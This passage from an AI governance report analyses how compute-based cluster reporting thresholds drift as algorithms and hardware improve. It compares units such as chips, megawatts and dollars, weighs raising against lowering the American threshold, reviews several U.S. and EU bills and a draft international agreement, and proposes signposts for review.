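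The American threshold isn't in the table because a run the size of GPT-4.5's would take only 19 days on a cluster just below it. The threshold could matter only for much larger runs. Suppose a capability first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4. A 90-day run on a cluster below the threshold could reach it after about five months if the compute it needs falls 3× a year, or after about ten weeks if it falls 10× a year. For a capability that first took 10^28 FLOP, the wait would be 3.2 years at the slower rate and 1.5 years at the faster one.

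The rate of algorithmic progress, a, affects the date most. Raising it from 3 to 10 brings the date forward by three years in the main example. The cluster's size, the utilisation and the length of the run have less effect because they appear inside a logarithm. Doubling any of them brings the date forward by about seven and a half months at 3× a year, and by less than four at 10×. Halving the draft's limit from 16 H100s to eight would delay the date by the same seven and a half months at 3× a year.

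The rate of efficiency progress is also the input that researchers know least well. Under Tadepalli's range of 1.5× to 7.5× a year, a run of concern would first fit below the threshold anywhere from three to 15 years after the original run. Tadepalli also simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or more people. Knowing the rate exactly would have removed 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing the five other inputs together.

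The second uncertainty is the starting figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI inferred from the model's test scores. For models with known compute, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's separate estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run imply 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. At 3× a year, starting from the top of that range would add almost two years to the crossing time, and starting from the estimate of 4 × 10^27 that Mertens and colleagues used would add almost four.

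Run length matters even less than the table suggests, because the formula gives when a run could start rather than when it would finish. At 3× a year, a two-year run on 16 H100s could start after 3.8 years and finish after 5.8, while a 90-day run could start after 5.7 years and finish after 5.9, so the capability arrives at almost the same time. At 10× a year, the two-year run finishes about ten months later than the 90-day one, because the developer must keep using the method it started with. Rapid progress makes a very long run pointless, so inspectors who count on having two years to notice a run might get only three months.

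Progress is also uneven. Reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed for some capabilities roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough illustration, in which a developer matches a model with $200 million of pre-training by spending about $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. A jump that size equals about two years of progress at the 3× rate, and nobody setting a threshold in early 2024 could have predicted it from the trend.

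### How each unit drifts

So far the limit has been fixed in computing speed. A limit in chips, megawatts or dollars allows a faster cluster each year. If the permitted speed grows by a factor of g a year, the crossing time becomes

t = ln(C0 / C_max) / ln(a × g)

In 2025, 16 H100s drew about 24 kilowatts, including their share of the data centre, and cost about $500,000. The table shows what would happen to a 90-day run in the GPT-4.5 example if the law had stated the same limit in each of these units.

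| Limit | Yearly growth in permitted speed | Growth over five years | Years with no algorithmic progress | Years at 3× | Years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, or the same speed in OP/s | None | None | Never | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 chips | 1.6× | 10× | 13 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 24 kilowatts | 1.34× | 4.3× | 21 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| $500,000 | 1.4× | 5.4× | 19 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Without algorithmic progress, a 90-day run of this size never fits below a limit set in operations per second. It eventually fits below the other limits, but only after 13 years or more, because GPT-4.5's compute so far exceeds what 16 H100s can do. If algorithms improve by 3× a year or more, that progress mostly determines when the run fits, and the choice of unit changes the date by less than two years.

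Hardware matters more where the gap between the run and the threshold is narrow. Suppose the order had covered clusters of more than 101,000 chips, the number of H100s that reach 10^20 OP/s in 16 bits. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about three times the speed of that many H100s. If chips improved by 1.6× a year, the run would fit within the limit in two and a half years, even if algorithms did not improve.

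The growth rates in the table are averages for leading clusters, except for the dollar figure, which is a middle estimate from the studies of price-performance. Actual change is less even. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled, so speed per chip rose by about a fifth in three months. The roughly 800,000 chips equaled two million H100s, so a limit of 16 chips would have permitted the equivalent of 40 H100s.

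A dollar threshold can also become stricter for reasons unrelated to risk. The rise in chip rents in 2026 would have had this effect for developers who rent their chips.

The meaning of an H100-equivalent can drift only if the law doesn't specify the conversion, and the draft agreement does specify it. Pilz and colleagues take each chip's speed in the fastest 8-, 16- or 32-bit format it supports and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. By this method, the Chinese systems in their data totaled 110,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Dividing the same systems' total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s by the H100's 16-bit speed instead gives about 190,000.

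### What the formula leaves out

C_max depends on the speed a cluster achieves, but a regulator knows only its peak speed. If the cluster reaches 17% of its 8-bit peak, as DeepSeek's did, instead of 50%, the GPT-4.5 example takes about a year longer to fit below the threshold at 3× a year and about half a year longer at 10×. But small clusters are easier to keep busy than large ones, and the small training runs on gaming cards reached 50% to 73% utilisation. So 50% is reasonable for 16 chips, though it would be high for 10,000.

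Memory may limit a training run before time does. Sixteen H100s can hold the training state of a model with at most 80 billion parameters. If a capability needs a larger model, the developer would have to move data in and out of slower memory to train it on those chips, even if they could finish the computation in time.

The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same while the required compute falls by a factor of hundreds. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small runs gain less from new algorithms than large ones, which would delay the crossing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated AI research could make algorithms improve faster than they do now, which would bring the crossing forward. It concludes that governments need to monitor more and more compute over time, or start by monitoring a great deal.

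C0's biggest omission is research, because it covers only the final training run, and a developer working on something new does many experiments first. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even though GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. The roughly $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 would be about 4% of the 2024 figure.

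*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the experiments behind 36 advances in training methods. Excluding nine that took negligible compute, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Those nine did not need long runs, because each new method gave results mathematically identical to the old one's, but testing them at scale still took a lot of hardware for a short time.

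The crossing times therefore apply to a developer who copies a method that someone else has published. They depend on larger developers continuing to find better methods on clusters far above the threshold. An agreement that stopped that research would lower *a*. If *a* fell to 1.5, a 90-day run on 16 H100s could not match GPT-4.5 for about 15 years.

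## How reporting rules can be kept up to date

A fixed cluster threshold goes out of date because cheaper hardware brings more owners above it and better algorithms let more runs of concern fit below it. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the price of the chips for a cluster at the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s fell by more than half, to about $1.1 billion. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given capability fell 27-fold, assuming a cautious rate of 3× a year. Raising the threshold would spare some owners from reporting but let even larger runs go unreported. Lowering it would cover more of the smaller runs but require more owners to report.

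Heim and Koessler examine this dilemma for training run thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They want regulators to use training compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Much of their reasoning also applies to clusters.

### The case for raising the threshold

The main argument for raising a threshold is that it would reduce the work that reporting creates. As price-performance improves, more developers can afford a given amount of compute. The regulator then has more companies to supervise, and the newcomers have less money and fewer staff. A higher threshold would exempt them. Heim and Koessler point out that better price-performance doesn't make a model trained with that amount of compute any more dangerous, and they warn that a regulator who raises the threshold to reduce this work accepts more risk.

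Regulators can also raise a reporting threshold for reasons unrelated to cost. They set precautionary thresholds low because nobody knows which models are dangerous, so they can raise a threshold if tests show that the models just above it are harmless. They can also raise it if society gets better at coping with attacks, or if AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers.

BIS invited comments on the numbers in its 2024 proposal. Industry complained about the burden of reporting, but three of the main business groups did not ask for a higher threshold. BIS estimated that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called this a vast underestimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that a report would need input from the staff who run the computers, build and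 test the models, forecast customer demand and handle legal questions.

The Chamber and CCIA both wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, and CCIA for one or two, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Both groups also asked whether an owner had to report the same cluster again every quarter. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, made similar requests and feared that the rule would burden start-ups.

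The reporting burden looks small compared with the cost of the hardware. If reporting takes 1,000 hours a year, three times the BIS estimate, and each hour costs $200, the annual cost is $200,000, or about 0.02% of the $1.1 billion that the chips cost. Few start-ups own a cluster of that size.

The same report would be a serious expense for small clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so spending $200,000 a year on reporting would amount to 40% of the purchase price. Cost is therefore a weak reason to raise the American threshold, but a strong reason not to lower it without also shortening the report. The report in U.S. Senate bill S.5616, for example, would include only a facility's location and its owner's name. A regulator could require only this information from small clusters and save the detailed questions for large ones.

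A threshold could also rise automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest that a run threshold could track the largest training run in the world, or stay at a tenth of its size. A cluster threshold could follow the same rule. A tenth of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, is about 110,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 101,000 H100s needed to reach the American threshold at 16-bit precision.

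If the largest single-site cluster keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, this automatic threshold would pass a million H100-equivalents in less than two years. The number of owners above it would probably stay small. But a cluster just below it could complete a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, six times the size of Grok 4's. Raising the threshold automatically limits the reporting burden, but it misses the runs that better algorithms have made possible on smaller clusters.

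### The case for lowering it, and the limits of enforcement

To keep a known capability out of reach of unreported clusters, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years, or to 1,000 if they improve 10× a year.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a proposed agreement, have given the clearest public judgement of how much harder. The table lists their judgement for each cluster size, along with how long a falling threshold would take to reach that size. The power figures include the rest of the data centre and assume 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin.

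| H100-equivalents | Drafters' judgement | Power with H100s | Power with Rubins | Years to reach at 3× | Years to reach at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 150 MW | 62 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 15 MW | 6.2 MW | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.5 MW | 620 kW | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 150 kW | 62 kW | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 16 | Challenging | 24 kW | 9.9 kW | 8.0 | 3.8 |

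Buildings and power use reveal the largest sites, and the press reports on many of them. Finding sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on the government of the country where the chips are. It can study distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report. International inspectors would oversee this work, but they would struggle if the government wanted to conceal a project.

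These judgements date from 2025 and will become outdated as chips improve. A thousand H100-equivalents now fit in four racks of Rubins and draw less than half as much power as a thousand H100s.

The drafters considered introducing the limit in stages. Governments would have ten days to bring every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a government that wanted to cheat more time to do so. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for fitting a treaty to what inspectors can detect. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

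Lowering the draft's limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress, assuming algorithms improve by 3× a year. It would also affect far more owners, since two Rubins exceed eight H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

A regulator may not need to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler regard that pace as the upper limit, because a capability that is dangerous today may be less so once people have learned to defend against it. They add that better algorithms can even be a reason to raise a threshold, because many small developers may come to train models above it.

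Secure monitoring built into chips could eventually make cluster size less important, because inspectors could check how chips were used without first gathering them in declared facilities. The drafters cite an estimate that monitoring able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after the estimate was published. They think engineers could add such monitoring to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Small clusters would still have to be found first, so the monitoring would not replace a register.

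### Testing the model or the developer instead

Since the relation between compute and capability keeps changing, some critics want reporting rules to stop relying on compute. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank in Washington, asked BIS to replace its compute thresholds with performance thresholds that would change as AI improved. It argued that a model trained with little compute could be more dangerous than one trained with a great deal, and the evidence on algorithmic efficiency supports this.

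The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It contains no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would design the tests for determining which models qualify, and would reassess them periodically. The developer of a frontier model would have to give the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days before release.

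A definition based on capabilities does not go out of date when chips or algorithms improve. But it can be applied only to a finished model, because a cluster has no capabilities to test. Heim and Koessler therefore reject capability tests as a first filter, since a regulator needs a measure that is available before or during training. The duties in Warner's bill also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own use might never trigger them.

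A law can also regulate the developer. The FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps a training-run threshold of 10^26 operations but applies many of its duties only to companies that also meet revenue and spending tests. This approach is attractive because it counts research and failed attempts, unlike a run threshold, which measures a single model.

But cheaper computing weakens a spending test. At late-2026 rental prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $240 million. Including experiments and staff, at the low end of the proportions that Cottier and colleagues found, the whole project would cost about $400 million. A company with only this project would fall short of the bill's $1 billion spending test, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or pay for an annual audit. A laboratory without revenue would also be exempt from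 both requirements, however much it spent.

These approaches work better together than alone. The EU AI Act already combines two of them by setting a threshold for training runs and letting a developer whose model exceeds it try to show that the model carries no systemic risk. Cluster reports could come before both steps, so that the regulator knows which companies are able to start a run above the threshold.

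### Who can change the number

Most of these laws and bills provide for revising their thresholds, but they differ in who decides and whether a threshold can be raised, lowered or both. Few of these provisions apply to clusters.

| Law or proposal | What can change | Who decides | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | Run and cluster thresholds | Commerce Secretary | Up or down | Regularly, as needed |
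| S.5616 | Run threshold | Congress, after advice from the Commerce Secretary | Up or down | Advice at least every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Run threshold | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Up or down | No schedule |
| FRONTIER Act | Run, revenue and spending thresholds | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
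| EU AI Act | Run threshold | European Commission | Up or down | When necessary |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Cluster limit | A new international agency | Up or down | As needed |

Biden's order gave officials the most freedom to change the thresholds, which they could have lowered as well as raised. BIS seems to have expected mainly to raise them. It predicted in the Federal Register that the rule would cover more companies as AI spread, but that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time."

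S.5616 required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years, based on whether models could pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Its definition of a covered data centre had no such clause, so its 10^20 OP/s threshold would have stayed in force until Congress amended it, even if the Secretary had recommended a lower threshold for training runs.

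The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of which models are covered, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. This would keep the decision with elected politicians and give companies some stability.

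It would also be slow. Over the programme's seven years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 2,200-fold if it fell threefold each year. To deal with this, the bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan, updated every year, that accounts for improving algorithms and includes proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware, but Congress would not have to act on it.

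The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would also require the Under Secretary to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Better algorithms are a reason to lower the run threshold, because they make models below 10^26 operations more capable. Cheaper hardware is a reason to lower the spending threshold, because it reduces what a developer has to spend. The Under Secretary could do neither, so the two provisions conflict. The restriction protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its own authority, but only Congress could respond if a model below the threshold proved dangerous.

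The EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since more efficient hardware changes who can afford a run but not the capability that a given number of FLOP produces. A regulator who treats hardware and algorithmic progress alike could easily move a threshold in the wrong direction.

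### Disclosure bills that use megawatts

The United States has no cluster reporting threshold in force, but new proposals in Congress would reveal where large data centres are. The sponsors are concerned about electricity bills, water and pollution, so most of their proposed thresholds are in megawatts.

The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), another Warner bill, covers data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they are used for AI. It exempts facilities that the federal government owns and runs for itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), by Senator Edward Markey, covers AI data centres above 50 megawatts and has a companion bill in the House.

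Another bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has a threshold of 100 megawatts, but it concerns who pays for electricity grid upgrades and does not require reports. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

The next table converts these thresholds into computing speed, assuming that AI chips use all of a site's power except what goes to cooling and other overheads.

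| Threshold | H100s | 16-bit speed (OP/s) | Rubins | 16-bit speed (OP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 16,700 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 10,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| 50 MW | 33,300 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10^19 |
| 100 MW | 66,700 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

Both disclosure bills would therefore cover a site with enough H100s or Rubins to reach 10^20 OP/s in 16 bits. Warner's threshold is also close to the power needed for a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Completing such a run in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 49 megawatts of H100s or 20 megawatts of Rubins.

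The match will not last. If efficiency improves by 1.34× a year, a 10^20 OP/s cluster will need less than 50 megawatts about nine months after Rubin and less than 25 about three years after it. The power needed also depends on the number format. In 8 bits, about 5,700 Rubins reach 10^20 OP/s and draw only 14 megawatts.

The content of the reports is a bigger limitation. Under Warner's disclosure bill, operators would report monthly electricity use, peak demand, water use, backup generators and power usage effectiveness, which is the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computers. They would not report chips or computing speed. An analyst could estimate from these figures how much power the computers use, but not how fast they are. A Rubin cluster does about 2.4 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an H100 cluster, and a site full of ordinary servers could draw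 the same power without training any AI models.

Regulators would learn more under Markey's bill, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write guidelines for reporting "performance per watt" as well as electricity use. Multiplying performance per watt by power gives computing speed, so the EPA could work out which sites exceed 10^20 OP/s, provided that its guidelines specified the number format used to measure performance. The agency would have to keep confidential business information out of the public version.

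The bill also treats "otherwise connected sites" as one data centre. It does not define "connected", but the wording could cover a cluster spread over several buildings.

Warner's bill also allows a long delay in reporting after a site opens. It requires an estimate 180 days before opening, about as early as BIS would have learned of a planned cluster, but the report on each calendar year is not due until the end of the next. The record for computing capacity at a single site has recently doubled every seven months, so a year-old figure can be far out of date.

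The bill would let officials check an operator's figures by asking its electricity and water suppliers for the same information, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent the suppliers from answering. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the fines of up to $100,000 a day. States could choose to receive the reports and enforce the rules themselves, and some might be stricter than others.

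A newer House bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require operators to disclose who owns each site and how much energy and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced it in late October 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Energy Information Administration would publish the results. Ownership matters for a cluster register because a regulator has to know whom to question.

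None of these disclosure bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, and Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory reporting to become an active issue in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Voters' concern about electricity prices may lead to a list of large data centres sooner than concern about dangerous AI does. Adding the number and type of chips to the reporting form would make that list usable as a register of clusters.

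### Signposts for a review

A review every two years can come too late. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. A regulator could do this with little effort by watching a few published figures and starting a full review when one of them passes a set level. This report suggests the levels in the last column, which assume a threshold of 10^20 OP/s set in October 2023. No law or agency uses them.

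| Signpost | Latest value | Source | Level that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips for a cluster at the threshold | $1.1 billion (end of 2025) | Calculated from Epoch AI's prices | Below $400 million |
| 16-bit speed of one rack | 2.9 × 10^17 OP/s (Rubin, 2026) | Nvidia | Above 10^18 OP/s |
| Smallest known cluster behind a near-frontier model | 2.0 × 10^18 OP/s (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | DeepSeek | Below 10^19 OP/s |
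| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | 3× as a cautious estimate, 10× plausible | Epoch AI and other studies | A tenfold fall since the threshold was set |
| Companies with a site above the threshold | About ten (May 2026) | Epoch AI | More than 15 |

When the chips for a cluster at the threshold cost $400 million, a complete site would cost about $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have spent that much to count as a large frontier developer. Companies too small to meet that test could then start to own clusters above the threshold. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, the chips will fall to this price around the end of 2028.

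If a rack reached 10^18 OP/s, a cluster at the threshold would need 100 racks, down from about 350 today. It would fit in a much smaller building, so inspectors would have to reconsider which sites they can find. The limit of 15 companies is the most that BIS expected its rule to cover at first.

The signpost level for the smallest cluster is a tenth of the threshold, because the leading companies' biggest clusters have about ten times the speed that the biggest runs need. If the smallest cluster falls below that level, the threshold may miss even the leading companies. DeepSeek's cluster was at 2% of the threshold, so this signpost would have prompted a review in December 2024. That figure is two years old, and a more recent model may have needed a smaller cluster.

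If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3× a year, it would have fallen tenfold by about the end of 2025. At 10× a year, it would have done so by October 2024. Both signposts that track missed runs have therefore passed their review levels, while the two that track burden, the price of a cluster and the number of owners, have not. The evidence favours lowering the American threshold over raising it.

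Deciding how far to lower the threshold is harder. A threshold of about 2,000 H100-equivalents would cover a cluster like DeepSeek's. That is between the size the drafters consider probably easy to find and the size at which they are unsure. Inspectors could probably enforce a threshold of 10,000, but it would still miss such a cluster.
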